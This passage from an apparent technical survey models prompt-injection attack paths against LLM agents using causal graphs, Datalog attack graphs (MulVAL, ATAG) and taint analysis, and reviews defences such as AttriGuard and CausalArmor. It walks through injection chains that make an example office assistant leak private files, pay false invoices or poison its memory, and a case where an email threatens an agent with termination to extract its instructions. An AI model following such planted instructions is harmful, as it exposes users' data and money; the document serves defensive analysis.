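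A designer can also make cuts temporary. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) describes a system that hides high-risk tools during steps that do not need them. For example, it can hide the tool for sending email while the agent summarises a message. In the paper's tests, this eliminated the high-risk calls that the injections were meant to trigger, and the agent could still complete tasks that required authorised use of such tools. The guarantee holds only if the software enforces the restriction and the records of what the user authorised are trustworthy.

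Two other systems calculate cuts while the agent is running. In *PACE* (2026), the software can only affect the agent's next tool call, so the calculation reduces to a choice between blocking the whole call and cutting the flow of data into its arguments. For the office assistant, that could mean blocking an email or removing its attachment. *Airlock* (2026) deals with compromised agents that share work with valuable sessions. It builds a graph of current activity, adds the next events that each agent's permissions allow, and looks for the minimum-weight cut that takes effect before the harm does. The graph excludes completed steps, so its size depends on how much is happening at once, not on how long the agents have been running.

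### Disclosure needs both a file and a way out

The assistant can leak a private file by email only if it both reads the file and sends its contents. A plain graph cannot express this requirement because each edge into a node is an alternative way to reach it, like the branches of an OR node in an attack tree. An edge from "read private file" to "private files disclosed" would wrongly imply that reading the file is enough.

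The assistant's edge list avoids that mistake by leaving the file read out of the paths, but this causes a different one. If the designer removed all access to private files, a program that follows the arrows and ignores the labels would still report six disclosure chains, none of which could work. A person would notice the problem because the preconditions on edges 7 and 11 mention the private data.

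To fix this, the analyst can borrow the AND node from attack trees. "A stranger's instruction is in the context" and "private data is in the context" would together lead to "the assistant prepares a message containing private data". Sending the message then discloses the data. Because a chain through an AND node branches, the analyst has to choose whether to measure its length by the longest branch or by the total number of steps. The logical rules in the next method handle such combinations directly.

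Checking permissions one call at a time has the same weakness as a plain graph. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "semantic privilege escalation" for a sequence of individually authorised calls whose combined effect exceeds what anyone intended to authorise. The user may have allowed the assistant to read the file and to send email, but not to email the file to a stranger.

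An AND node can also reveal cuts that need fewer controls, because removing any one of its requirements blocks it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* applies this reasoning to a large-scale attack whose several routes share six necessary conditions. Blocking any one of the six stops every route, and a reliable authorisation check outside the model could do this on its own. Without such a check, the defender has to combine two or three measures to close the routes individually.

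All six of the office assistant's disclosure chains need private data. The designer could therefore stop them with a rule that no session may both read a stranger's text and open private files, in either order. The rule would have to cover the shell as well as the file tool. The assistant would keep both abilities but could no longer do tasks that need them together, such as using an internal price list to answer a customer's email.

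### Memory creates loops

The assistant's notes could defeat that rule by carrying text from one session into another. They also create a loop in the graph, because the context leads to the notes and the notes lead back to the context. Dehghantanha and Homayoun define their graph as acyclic, which means it can't contain loops.

A loop does not affect PED, because the shortest path never goes around it, but it can cause serious gaps in a list of chains. Many path-finding programs avoid endless loops by never visiting the same node twice. Such a program would find the ten direct chains but miss "email → context → notes → context → send email" and every other delayed variant, because the context appears twice in each.

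The solution is to unroll the graph over time, with a separate copy of each node for each session. The delayed path becomes:

email in session 1 → context in session 1 → notes → context in session 2 → send email in session 2

No arrow goes backward in time, so the loop disappears. Ten chains cause harm in session 2 through text that arrives in that session, and another ten through text from session 1. The total of 20 matches the inventory's count including the delayed variants.

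The raw path count becomes misleading as sessions are added. In each session between the first and the last, a note can stay in storage, or the assistant can read it and write it down again. Over k sessions, this gives 2^(k−2) routes from the first context to the last. Ten sessions give 2^8 = 256 routes, all describing much the same attack. The analyst should therefore count combinations of input, action, harm and delay instead of paths. Two copies of the session are enough to find all 20 of the assistant's chains, though finding an attack that combines notes from two earlier sessions would require three.

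The order of events can also rule out a path. *Conflux* (2026) describes an agent that needs input from two people, Ava and Ben. Ben's input can block Ava's action if the agent reads it before acting, but if the agent acts first, it can complete Ava's task without Ben's influence. An analyst can represent this by unrolling the graph into time steps, so that text arriving at step five has no path to an action at step three.

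Unrolling helps in choosing where to protect memory. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* recommends letting the agent store untrusted text but automatically loading only entries with a fixed format, a limited scope and little authority in later sessions. The office assistant could then automatically load a saved supplier address next week, but not a saved instruction.

Deleting the original email would not close the delayed chains, because its text would still be in the notes. Yang and colleagues stress that recovering from an attack takes more than removing its source. The owner also has to find and repair every copy and revoke any access the attacker gained.

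### What "causal" means

An edge in the assistant's graph shows that a stranger's text could influence an action, which computer scientists call reachability. The edge does not show that a particular email caused the assistant to send a particular file, since the assistant might have sent the file anyway.

To establish cause, someone has to change one thing and see whether the outcome changes. Judea Pearl's *Causality* (2000), a standard work on the subject, makes this distinction precise with the notation do(x), which means setting x from outside instead of merely observing it. The effect of an email on whether the assistant sends a file would be:

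effect = P(send | do(email present)) − P(send | do(email absent))

A model can respond differently to the same context, so the analyst has to run each version several times to estimate the probability P. If the assistant sent the file in 18 of 20 runs with the email and in none of 20 without it, the estimated effect would be 0.9. The rest of the context would have to be the same in both versions.

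Yang and colleagues draw the same distinction for multi-agent systems. A record of a run can show where harm travelled, but showing which interaction caused it requires a comparison. They recommend testing a suspected path by replaying the run under controlled conditions or removing part of it. Such evidence is scarce. Of the 44 security evaluations they examined, 20 looked at full records of what the agents did, but only one of those included an explicit graph of how events depended on one another.

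Some reachable paths may also be impossible to trigger. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) built graphs of five widely used coding agents, with guards as constraints on the paths. It proposed 70 paths, an average of 14 per agent, and confirmed 44 of them (62.86%) as vulnerabilities by running attacks. Each of the other 26 may be blocked by a guard, or the system may have failed to find an attack that worked.

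*Conflux* defines privilege escalation as an action that, in a given run, was influenced by at least one party not authorised for it. If the assistant reads a stranger's newsletter and then sends an email that the user requested, the graph contains a path from the newsletter to the email, but sending the email counts as escalation only if the newsletter influenced it.

Software can test whether untrusted input influenced a tool call before the call takes effect. *CausalArmor* (Le and Pfister, 2026) removes one part of the context at a time and measures how much each part contributed to a proposed privileged action. If an untrusted passage contributed more than the user's request, the system cleans that passage, so it doesn't have to clean everything the agent reads. A known weakness of removing one part at a time is that if an attacker plants the same instruction in two emails, removing either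 one may change nothing, so neither looks responsible.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead weakens all the outside text together. Before each tool call, it reruns the current step with a version of the text that keeps the facts but has less power to instruct the model. It keeps the agent's earlier actions the same so that the two runs don't differ for unrelated reasons. If the model still proposes essentially the same call, AttriGuard allows it. If the call disappears or changes substantially, AttriGuard treats the original call as the likely result of an injection.

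He et al. tested this defence with four models on two benchmarks. No fixed attack succeeded, the agents' usefulness fell by about 3%, and the number of tokens processed roughly doubled. Attackers who knew the defence and could keep adjusting their text succeeded 6.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% for the other defences in that test. The results are strong, but He et al. acknowledge that the method has no proof of security.

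They also exclude cases in which the user explicitly lets outside content decide what the agent does, such as "complete the to-do list in this file". This exclusion covers the fake installation guide that Kim and colleagues describe. The harmful command came from the attacker, but the user also wanted the agent to follow the guide. A causal test alone cannot determine whether the user should have trusted the guide.

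Reachability is the better standard for listing an agent's exposure, because an experiment covers only one text, one model and one setting. The graph should keep a path even if a test fails to demonstrate it, with a note of what the analyst tried. Cause matters more when investigating an incident or deciding whether to allow a call, because almost every action by the office assistant could follow something a stranger wrote.

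### Causal diagrams as instructions to the agent

Researchers have also given causal graphs to agents to help them make safer choices. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses causal influence diagrams, which have three kinds of node. Chance nodes represent outside circumstances, decision nodes represent the agent's choices, and utility nodes represent what the agent should achieve or avoid. The diagrams are acyclic, like the causal threat graph.

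The agent's model creates a causal graph from the user's task and the available actions, and software checks the graph for structural errors such as loops. The software then adds the graph to the prompt as text, and the model uses it to consider the consequences of each action. The model can update the graph as it learns more. For a coding agent, a simple graph might link a script's content and the decision to run it to two outcomes, helpfulness and safety.

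On MobileSafetyBench, which tests agents that operate a phone, GPT-4o with diagrams refused 80.0% of high-risk tasks. Without updates to the diagrams, it refused only 37.1%, because many risks emerged during the task. In one task, the user asked the agent to follow a friend's suggestion, which turned out to be part of a planned theft. On RedCode-Exec, a test with harmful code, GPT-4o's refusal rate rose from 30.78% with an ordinary safety prompt to 46.88% with diagrams. The attack success rate fell from 54.23% to 41.84%, which is still high.

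Hahm and colleagues also tested ten phone tasks with indirect prompt injections. The table shows how many injections each model resisted:

| Model | Ordinary safety prompt | Causal diagram |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The test was small and used models from 2024. The diagrams roughly tripled the cost of each action. The comparison with an ordinary safety prompt does not show whether the causal structure itself helped or the model benefited from thinking longer about consequences.

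These diagrams serve a different purpose from a causal threat graph. An analyst draws a threat graph outside the agent, where a stranger's email cannot change it, but the agent's model writes and updates its own diagram, so an attacker may be able to influence it. Hahm and colleagues found that Gemini and Qwen added incorrect nodes in response to injections. Such a diagram may make the office assistant less likely to follow a planted instruction, but it would not remove any of the eleven edges.

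### The same chains in three forms

The table compares how OWASP's agentic threat list, the attack trees and the causal graph represent the office assistant's chains. The last two rows concern conditions and design changes that affect several chains.

| Case | Threat list | Attack trees | Causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains 1 and 2: files sent by email | Goal hijack (ASI01), with chain 1 as the obvious example | Disclosure tree: plant, read, send by email | Email or web page → context → send email → disclosure |
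| Chains 3 and 4: files uploaded by the shell | Unexpected code execution (ASI05), but easy to overlook | Disclosure tree: plant, read, upload | Email or web page → context → shell → disclosure |
| Chains 5 and 6: hostile software installed | Unexpected code execution (ASI05), with chain 5 as the obvious example | Host tree: plant, run command | Email or web page → context → shell → host compromised |
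| Chains 7 and 8: false invoice paid | Human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09), with chain 7 as the obvious example | Money tree: plant invoice, submit, approve | Email or web page → context → payment (human approval) → money lost |
| Chains 9 and 10: files leaked in a web address | No entry name suggests it | Disclosure tree: plant, read, send in an address | Email or web page → context → fetch → disclosure |
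| Delayed variants | Memory and context poisoning (ASI06) | Extra leaves in every planting branch | A path through the notes, once the analyst unrolls the graph |
| Disclosure needs private data | Not shown | An AND node | A precondition on an edge, or an added AND node |
| The assistant starts reading calendar invitations | The same ten answers | Three new leaves | One new edge |

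## Deriving attack paths from facts and rules

An analyst who draws a causal threat graph has to think of every edge. A program can derive the edges instead if the analyst gives it facts about the system and general rules about how attacks proceed. It produces a logical attack graph, in which each step follows from stated facts by a stated rule.

### Facts, rules and MulVAL

Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005), in *MulVAL*, built a program of that name to find attack routes through company networks. Its facts and rules are in Datalog, a small logic language. A typical fact looks like this:

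```
vulExists(webServer, 'CAN-2002-0392', httpd).
```

It records that the program httpd on the machine webServer has the flaw with that catalogue number. A rule has the form

L₀ :- L₁, …, Lₙ

and means that the conclusion L₀ is true if all the conditions L₁ to Lₙ are true. Logicians call such a rule a Horn clause. Names that begin with a capital letter are variables, so one rule can apply to any machine or program.

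Under one MulVAL rule, an attacker can run code on a machine if a program there accepts network connections, the attacker can reach it, and it has a flaw that gives a remote attacker the program's privileges. Under another, an attacker who can run code on one machine can reach every machine that the network lets it contact. MulVAL can apply the two rules repeatedly to derive attack paths across several machines.

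MulVAL derives everything that follows from the facts and stores each conclusion to avoid deriving it again. It then compares the access an attacker could gain with the owner's policy, which prohibits anything it does not explicitly allow.

Scanners supply many of the facts. Ou and colleagues recorded individual flaws as facts and wrote rules only for general methods of attack, such as planting a Trojan horse. A newly discovered flaw therefore requires a new fact but rarely a new rule.

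### Why the graph stays small

*A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* (Ou, Boyer and McQueen, 2006) turns MulVAL's record of its reasoning into a graph whose nodes are facts and rule applications. A rule application needs every fact that leads into it, like an AND node in an attack tree, while a derived fact needs only one rule application, like an OR node. In the paper's example, an attacker breaks into a web server, gains the ability to change files on a file server in either of two ways, and plants a Trojan horse that someone at a workstation later runs.

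In some earlier tools, each node in the graph was a snapshot of the whole network. With n yes-or-no conditions, there can be up to 2ⁿ snapshots, so twenty conditions allow more than a million. Taking the same independent steps in a different order also produces a different path. When Ou and colleagues tried one such tool on 10 machines with 5 flaws each, it ran for about 15 minutes and produced a graph with 10 million edges.

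Each node in a logical attack graph represents a single condition, so the graph's size grows only polynomially with the size of the network. MulVAL generated graphs for fully connected networks of 1,000 machines on a Pentium 4 computer with 1 GB of memory. The number of separate routes through a graph can still grow exponentially, and an earlier version that listed routes one by one encountered this growth on a real network of 20 machines.

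*Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (2002) had already identified monotonicity, the assumption that makes such savings possible. Under this assumption, one successful exploit never removes the conditions for another, so the attacker never has to backtrack. This usually suits LLM agents, because text that has entered the context tends to stay there. But some defences take abilities away from the agent, and the analyst has to model those with care.

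### A program for the office assistant

Suppose the analyst has recorded email as the office assistant's only way of sending data and has listed web access only as an input. The following program covers disclosure:

```
stranger_writes(email).
stranger_writes(web_page).
private(files).
reads(assistant, email).
reads(assistant, web_page).
reads(assistant, files).
has_tool(assistant, send_email).
sends_out(send_email).
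sends_out(shell).
sends_out(fetch).

steered(A, S)    :- reads(A, S), stranger_writes(S).
holds_private(A) :- reads(A, S), private(S).
disclosed(S, T)  :- steered(A, S), holds_private(A),
                    has_tool(A, T), sends_out(T).
```

A stands for an agent, S for a source of text and T for a tool. The `sends_out` facts describe tools in general, so they include the shell and the fetch tool even though the analyst has not yet given the assistant either one. The `steered` rule is based on the cautious assumption that the model may follow anything a stranger writes. Under the `disclosed` rule, a leak requires the same agent to be open to steering, hold private data and have a tool that sends data out.

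The derivation takes two rounds:

| Round | Conditions met | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant reads email, and strangers write email | `steered(assistant, email)` |
| 1 | The assistant reads web pages, and strangers write them | `steered(assistant, web_page)` |
| 1 | The assistant reads the files, and they are private | `holds_private(assistant)` |
| 2 | Email can steer the assistant, which holds private data and can send email | `disclosed(email, send_email)` |
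| 2 | Web pages can steer the assistant, which holds private data and can send email | `disclosed(web_page, send_email)` |

A third round adds nothing, so the program stops. The two disclosures are chains 1 and 2 from the inventory.

The analyst now adds one fact, `has_tool(assistant, fetch)`. The `disclosed` rule applies twice more and produces chains 9 and 10, in which private data leaves in a web address. Nobody had to think of those chains for this assistant, but someone had to know that fetches send data out. Adding the shell in the same way produces chains 3 and 4. Similar rules for host compromise and payments would produce the rest of the ten chains.

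Deleting `reads(assistant, files)` removes `holds_private(assistant)` and every disclosure with it. A plain causal graph would still report six chains. But the program is now too optimistic, because the shell can open the private files as well. One more fact and one more rule correct this:

```
opens(shell, files).
reads(A, S) :- has_tool(A, T), opens(T, S).
```

With these lines in place, removing the assistant's file tool prevents no disclosure as long as the shell remains.

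Long-term memory needs two facts and a rule:

```
reads(assistant, notes).
writes(assistant, notes).
stranger_writes(P) :- steered(A, S), writes(A, P).
```

Any place that a steered agent can write to now counts as a place where strangers write, so the notes become an untrusted source. The program then derives three delayed disclosures, one for each tool that sends data out. The loop from the assistant to its notes and back is harmless because deriving a known fact again adds nothing. The inventory has six delayed disclosures because it lists notes from email separately from notes from web pages. An extra argument recording the origin would restore that distinction.

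The memory rule also derives an attack path missing from the causal graph's edge list, in which the shell saves a stranger's text among the private files and the assistant later treats that text as trusted. To derive this path, the analyst only has to add the fact `writes(assistant, files)`.

Datalog never withdraws a conclusion, so this program can't directly represent a guard that blocks the private files once the assistant has read a stranger's text. The analyst can instead model two kinds of session as two agents. One reads email and web pages but has no access to private files, even through a shell, while the other reads the files but no outside text. Neither agent then meets all the conditions for disclosure. If both can use the same notes, however, the memory rule passes the stranger's text to the agent that reads the files, and the program derives the disclosures again.

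### ATAG

Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *ATAG*, extended MulVAL to applications made of several cooperating LLM agents. The analyst describes the application, ATAG adds known weaknesses of the models it uses, and MulVAL derives the graph. The description consists of these facts:

| Fact | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `inputAgent`, `outputAgent` | The agent that receives the user's request, and the one that produces the final output |
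| `execCode` | A tool that an agent can use |
| `hacl` | One agent passes data directly to another |
| `dataFlow` | Agents exchange data through shared storage |
| `externalInteraction` | An agent exchanges data with an outside service |
| `llmEngine` | The model that an agent runs on |
| `vulExists` | An attack that works on a given model |
| `missingGuardrail` | A protection that an agent lacks |

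No standard catalogue of flaws in language models existed, so Gandhi and colleagues started one, the LLM vulnerability database (LVD). In June 2025 it held 44 records on 37 model versions, drawn from three papers and their own attacks. Each record lists the attack, the exact model version, an OWASP category, an ATLAS technique, the tools the model had, the kind of harm, the severity and, where known, the success rate. One record describes a single malicious file planted among the documents that a Llama 3 model searches. The file makes the model misbehave when a trigger appears in a user's question, with a success rate of 64%.

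ATAG lists attack paths by starting with each rule application that depends only on facts and adding whatever step its conclusion makes possible. If several steps could come next, ATAG copies the path for each one and extends every copy until it reaches a final goal.

ATAG also calculates a risk score for each path. When a rule reaches a new goal, ATAG scores that goal by multiplying the success rates of the attacks the rule uses, the scores of the earlier goals it depends on, and a score stored with the rule. If several rules reach the same goal, ATAG uses the highest score. The path's score is the score of its final goal.

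Individual agents get a different score, which is the success rate of attacks on the agent's model multiplied by its number of connections. The number of connections is a rough proxy for how much damage a compromised agent could do.

### A trip planner and an email responder

Gandhi and colleagues attacked two applications they had built on GPT-4o mini and generated a graph for each. One is a trip planner with three agents that run in sequence. The first extracts the destination and dates from the user's request, the second researches the city on the web, and the third writes the itinerary.

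The attacker inserts an instruction into the user's request for a trip to Palermo, telling the planner to prefer a particular blog. The research agent reads the blog, which contains invisible text praising a bar at coordinates the attacker has chosen. The itinerary then sends the traveller there. ATAG's graph contains one path with three steps: prompt injection at the first agent, excessive agency at the second and misinformation at the third.

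The email responder has an orchestrator that delegates work to four agents: a fetcher that retrieves mail, a categorizer and a prioritizer that sort it, and a drafter that writes and sends replies. The attacker first sends test messages to learn which ones get a reply. The next email threatens the categorizer with termination and asks it to include its own instructions in its output, and the drafter sends that output back to the attacker. A final email, marked urgent, asks for a list of recent messages with subjects such as "Confidential". The drafter searches the mailbox and replies with the senders, the subjects and the start of each message.

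The graph for this attack has six steps:

| Step | Agent | Weakness | Earlier steps required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Prompt injection | None |
| 2 | Fetcher | Fetches malicious mail | 1 |
| 3 | Categorizer | Gives in to threats | 2 |
| 4 | Categorizer | Miscategorizes mail | 2 |
| 5 | Drafter | Leaks instructions | 1 and 3 |
| 6 | Drafter | Leaks private data | 1, 4 and 5 |

Applying ATAG's path search to these steps gives four paths: 1→6, 1→5→6, 1→2→4→6 and 1→2→3→5→6. Step 6 needs steps 4 and 5 as well as step 1, so 1→6 is not a shortcut. All four paths are parts of one attack, so an owner who counted paths would wrongly conclude that there were four ways in.

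Gandhi and colleagues give no numerical risk score for either application. They stole GPT-4o mini's instructions in an attack on the email responder, but their record for it has no success rate, which is one of the formula's inputs. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Tayouri and colleagues, 2026), the version published in conference proceedings, applies the method to three applications instead of two.

### Rules that contain the attack

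From the two case studies, Gandhi and colleagues conclude that ATAG "successfully captured all demonstrated vulnerabilities and attack paths". This is weak evidence because the rules already describe the attacks. The three rules for misinformation describe an input agent that accepts a malicious link, a connected agent that visits outside sites, and a connected output agent that repeats what it receives. These are the three steps of the trip planner attack. The six rules for data leakage match the email attack in the same way. Both sets of rules describe specific attack procedures, unlike MulVAL's original rules, which describe general methods.

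If the database has a suitable record for the office assistant's model, the published rules can derive that the assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection. Every later step requires a connection from another agent, and the assistant is a single agent, so the rules derive none of its ten chains. Giving the assistant a shell would not change this, because none of the nine rules has a condition about tools.

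ATAG is meant for applications with several agents and lets users add rules, so this doesn't mean it fails at its intended purpose. It does mean the case studies can't show whether ATAG would find an attack its authors had not thought of. A better test would fix the rules in advance, apply them to an application built by someone else, and compare the graph with attacks that independent testers find.

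A rule can also include unnecessary preconditions. In the email responder, the rule for the private data leak requires the drafter to have leaked instructions first. The attacker did obtain the instructions first, but used them for reconnaissance, and someone who guessed how the application worked could perhaps have skipped that step. If an owner stopped the instruction leak, the data leak would disappear from the graph even though the drafter could still search the mailbox on a stranger's behalf.

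Guardrails have a similar effect. Five of the nine rules require a `missingGuardrail` fact, including the ones that start each attack. Once the owner adds a filter and deletes the fact for the first agent, every later step disappears, as if the filter stopped every attack. In the email responder, the graph begins at the orchestrator because it receives the user's request, but the hostile text arrives by email through the fetcher. Filtering the user's requests could therefore remove the whole path from the model while leaving the attacker's email unfiltered.

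It is safer to keep the path and name the guard that has to fail. For the office assistant's payments, the rule could be:

```
money_lost(S) :- steered(A, S), has_tool(A, T), pays(T),
                 guard_fails(approval).
```

The analyst first runs the program with `guard_fails(approval)` as a fact, which keeps chains 7 and 8 on the list. The analyst then removes the fact and runs the program again to see which chains depend entirely on the approver.

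### What the risk scores leave out

ATAG multiplies success rates, which is correct only if the steps succeed or fail independently. If each of the trip planner's three attacks worked 60% of the time, independence would give:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216

But all three agents run on the same model. If wording that deceives the first agent also deceives the other two, the attack succeeds whenever the first step does, and the true figure approaches 0.6. The separate rates alone are compatible with anything from 0 to 0.6, so the owner would have to test the whole path to find the true figure.

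An attacker can also retry, and even with a 0.216 chance of success per attempt, the probability of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.784¹⁰, or about 91%.

The email responder reveals another problem, because its steps share ancestors. Step 1 feeds step 6 directly and also feeds it through steps 2, 3, 4 and 5. ATAG's formula multiplies its success rate in each time. With a rate of 0.6 for every attack and a rule score of 1, the calculation goes as follows:

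| Step | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 × step 1 | 0.6² |
| 3 and 4 | 0.6 × step 2 | 0.6³ each |
| 5 | 0.6 × step 1 × step 3 | 0.6⁵ |
| 6 | 0.6 × step 1 × step 4 × step 5 | 0.6¹⁰ |

The final score is 0.006. Six independent steps that each had to succeed once would give 0.6⁶, or 0.047, almost eight times as much. The formula therefore understates the risk even when the steps are independent, as it assumes. To fix this, the program could collect the distinct steps that lead to a goal and count each one once.

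The rates become outdated quickly. *LLM Vulnerability Database Schema*, which documents the LVD, lists the database's three source papers, from 2023 and 2024. An owner whose agents run on a newer model will find either old rates for other models or no rates.

A missing record matters more than an old one, because each of ATAG's nine rules requires a `vulExists` fact for the agent's model. The database would have no records for a model released last week, so ATAG would derive no attacks. The empty graph would mean only that nobody had recorded a test. Assuming that every model is vulnerable until there is evidence otherwise would avoid this problem, and that caution suits an enumeration.

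### Who writes the rules

MulVAL's own rules cover networks, so someone has to write more for each new kind of system. *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (Soeiro, Robert and Zacchiroli, 2025) extends MulVAL by hand to attacks that spread through the making and distribution of software. It defines eight relations between machines, build environments, build steps and pieces of software, such as "this file was input to that build step". It also adds terms for malicious software, signing keys, certificates and escapes from isolation, and rules that connect all of these with MulVAL's existing ones.

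The rules can follow an attack through any number of builds. Malicious software on a machine compromises that machine's build environments, whatever those environments produce is malicious too, and the product may end up on another machine. This resembles the Cline breach, but the rules would not have found Cline's weak point on their own. Soeiro and colleagues assume that separate build environments are isolated unless a flaw or a dependency connects them, so someone would have had to record that the two workflows shared a cache.

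Language models can reduce the work of writing rules. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting. Towards Neuro-Symbolic Vulnerability Hunting* (Stevanovic and Wachter, 2026) uses Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o to turn descriptions of attacks into MulVAL rules. The graphs are meant to guide an agent that tests websites for weaknesses, so the agent is the attacker rather than the target. General rules describe techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. More specific rules connect those techniques to what three scanning programs can detect on a website. The models had to reuse a vocabulary that people had reviewed, and people also inspected the website rules.

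Stevanovic and Wachter tested the pipeline on 54 hacking exercises with known solutions. For each, they checked whether the graph reached a goal and whether its paths included the kinds of flaw needed to solve the exercise.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Exercises with a path to a goal | 54 of 54 |
| Exercises with every required kind of flaw in the paths | 28 (51.9%) |
| Exercises with some of the required kinds | 2 |
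| Exercises with none | 24 (44.4%) |
| Average share of paths unrelated to the solution | 83.9% |
| Median time per exercise | 24.9 seconds |

Every graph contained a path to a goal, yet in 24 cases no path included a flaw that the solution needed. A complete-looking path is therefore very weak evidence that the rules are right. The pipeline also did poorly on combinations of flaws. Of the four exercises that required two kinds of flaw, only one had a graph that contained both.

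The share of unrelated paths may overstate how many paths were wrong. Stevanovic and Wachter compared the paths only with the intended solutions, and some of the others may describe real attacks that the exercise's designers didn't plan, though nobody checked how many.

They did not measure how many of the drafted rules were correct. The results also cannot show whether a flaw was missed because of a rule, a scanner or the software that translates the scanner's output into facts. They left for later whether the graphs help an agent find weaknesses. The times cover running the pipeline, not writing and reviewing the rules. The hours people spend checking each draft would be the most useful figure for someone choosing between hand-written and drafted rules, since drafting now takes little effort.

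Small mistakes are hard to see in either case. A misspelled name, for example, can shorten the list of attacks without producing an error message. In the trip planner's published facts, the research agent appears as both `travelResearch` and `travelRsrch`, and the last agent as both `itineraryGeneration` and `itineraryGen`. Datalog treats these as four different agents, so the program as printed would derive only the first step of the attack. The published graph shows all three steps, so the working version presumably uses consistent names.

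An analyst can catch many such mistakes by checking every name in the facts against the inventory. Each rule also needs tests on at least one small system where it should apply and one where it should not. For the office assistant's `disclosed` rule, the first could be an agent that reads email, opens private files and can send messages, and the second could be the same agent without access to private files. Programs that recover an agent's connections from its source code could supply some of the facts, leaving the analyst more time for the rules.

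## Recovering paths from source code and execution traces

An agent's source code contains many of the facts that a logical attack graph needs, such as which tools the agent has and which values they act on. A program can extract these facts, so the analyst doesn't have to enter them by hand. Records of the agent's runs can supply others.

### Following data from source to sink

Taint analysis traces untrusted data through a program. The analyst specifies the sources where this data enters and the sinks, which are operations that could do harm with it. The analysis marks every value from a source as tainted and passes the mark on when the program copies the value, joins it to other text or hands it to another function. Some operations, such as a parameterised database query, remove the mark. If a tainted value reaches a sink, the analysis reports the path.

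Static taint analysis recovers paths by reading the code without running it. When a website inserts a form field into a database command, the path is a short series of assignments, all visible in the code.

In an LLM agent, the model interrupts that series. The office assistant reads an email and adds the text to the model's context, and the model returns a shell command. No assignment connects a sentence in the email to the command, because the connection runs through the model. An analysis can handle this by treating all model output as tainted. TaintP2X (2026), for example, traces values generated by a model to sensitive operations.

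This is the same cautious assumption as in the logic program's `steered` rule, and it leaves the part of each chain before the model unexplained. An agent that reads strangers' email and one that reads only its owner's files look the same from the model onward, so the manual inventory is still needed to show who can write to each input.

Agent frameworks, the libraries that many developers use to build agents, cause a second difficulty. A developer can turn an ordinary function into a tool by placing a short marker, called a decorator, above it:

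```
@tool
def run_command(command):
    subprocess.run(command, shell=True)
```

The decorator registers `run_command`, and the framework sends its name and description to the model. When the model returns a tool call with that name, the framework finds the function and runs it. Nothing else in the program needs to call `run_command`, so an analysis that follows only ordinary calls would treat it as unused.

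*AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou et al., 2026) gives an example with two agents, one that searches the web and one that sends email. One argument lets the first agent hand its work to the second, another gives them a shared memory, and a setting on the email tool requires approval. Together these determine whether text from a web page can lead to an email and whether a person has to approve it, even though none of them is a call from one agent's code to the other's.

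### The same command in three tools

A command call like the one in `run_command` would worry a reviewer in any program. Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, a preprint from October, argues that the call alone reveals little about the risk, and illustrates this with three tools that contain the same call. For the office assistant, they could look like this:

```
@tool
def run_any(command):
    subprocess.run(command, shell=True)

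@tool
def show_date(command):
    command = "date"
    subprocess.run(command, shell=True)

@tool
def run_listed(command):
    if command not in ALLOWED:
        return "Command not allowed"
    subprocess.run(command, shell=True)
```

A search for the command-execution call returns identical matches in three tools. The first runs whatever the model supplies. The second replaces the model's value with a constant, so an attacker can only make it display the date. The third runs the model's value only if it is on an allowlist.

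Taint analysis can rule out the second tool. The third is harder to rule out, because its safety depends on what the list contains and how the code checks commands against it. The version above requires an exact match. If the code checked only the first word, the model could write a permitted command, a semicolon and then any other command, and the shell would run both.

### AgentSecGraph

Cui's tool, AgentSecGraph, records these differences. It finds every use in the code of an operation from a predefined list and treats each as a candidate for closer study. It then works backward from the values the operation uses. If a constant has replaced the original value, as in `show_date`, the dependency ends there.

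Each candidate o gets its own small graph and a context with seven parts:

C(o) = ⟨R, S, D, T, P, G, E⟩

| Part | What it records | For `run_listed` |
|---|---|---|
| R, agent relevance | Whether the operation belongs to something an agent can use | The decorator makes the function a tool |
| S, source | Where the value comes from | The `command` parameter |
| D, dependency | Whether the source may influence the operation | The parameter reaches the call |
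| T, trust boundary | Whether less trusted data may reach a more privileged part | Text from the model reaches the host |
| P, privilege | The authority the operation has | Not visible in this code |
| G, guard | Any check that may limit the operation | The allowlist |
| E, external effect | The kind of effect outside the program | A process starts on the host |

Most of the graph's edge names begin with "may". A source may influence a value, data may cross a boundary, a guard may limit the operation, and the operation may cause an effect. A `may_guard` edge records that the code contains a check, but someone still has to verify that the check works.

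Cui ran AgentSecGraph on 67 public repositories with 37,542 source files. It found 23,866 candidates in 65 of the repositories and took 50.8 minutes on a laptop. Of these, 41.15% had evidence of a dependency and 12.88% had a possible guard. None had explicit evidence of privilege.

The seven parts provide fewer than seven independent measurements. The counts for source, dependency and trust boundary are identical, and Cui warns against treating them as three independent results. AgentSecGraph assigns the external effect automatically from the type of operation, so every candidate has one. Since privilege is empty, the useful signals are the dependency, the guard and the evidence that an agent framework exposes the operation. Only 3.14% of candidates have evidence of this exposure, so many of the others could be ordinary code that no agent can call.

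The results also vary greatly between types of operation:

| Operation | Candidates | Dependency evidence | Possible guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a file | 5,013 | 84.14% | 12.61% |
| Read a file | 4,182 | 65.28% | 25.39% |
| Access the network | 1,157 | 47.80% | 10.46% |
| Send a message or email | 164 | 42.68% | 19.51% |
| Run a command | 2,722 | 34.28% | 11.57% |
| Call an external tool | 5,344 | 11.28% | 1.37% |

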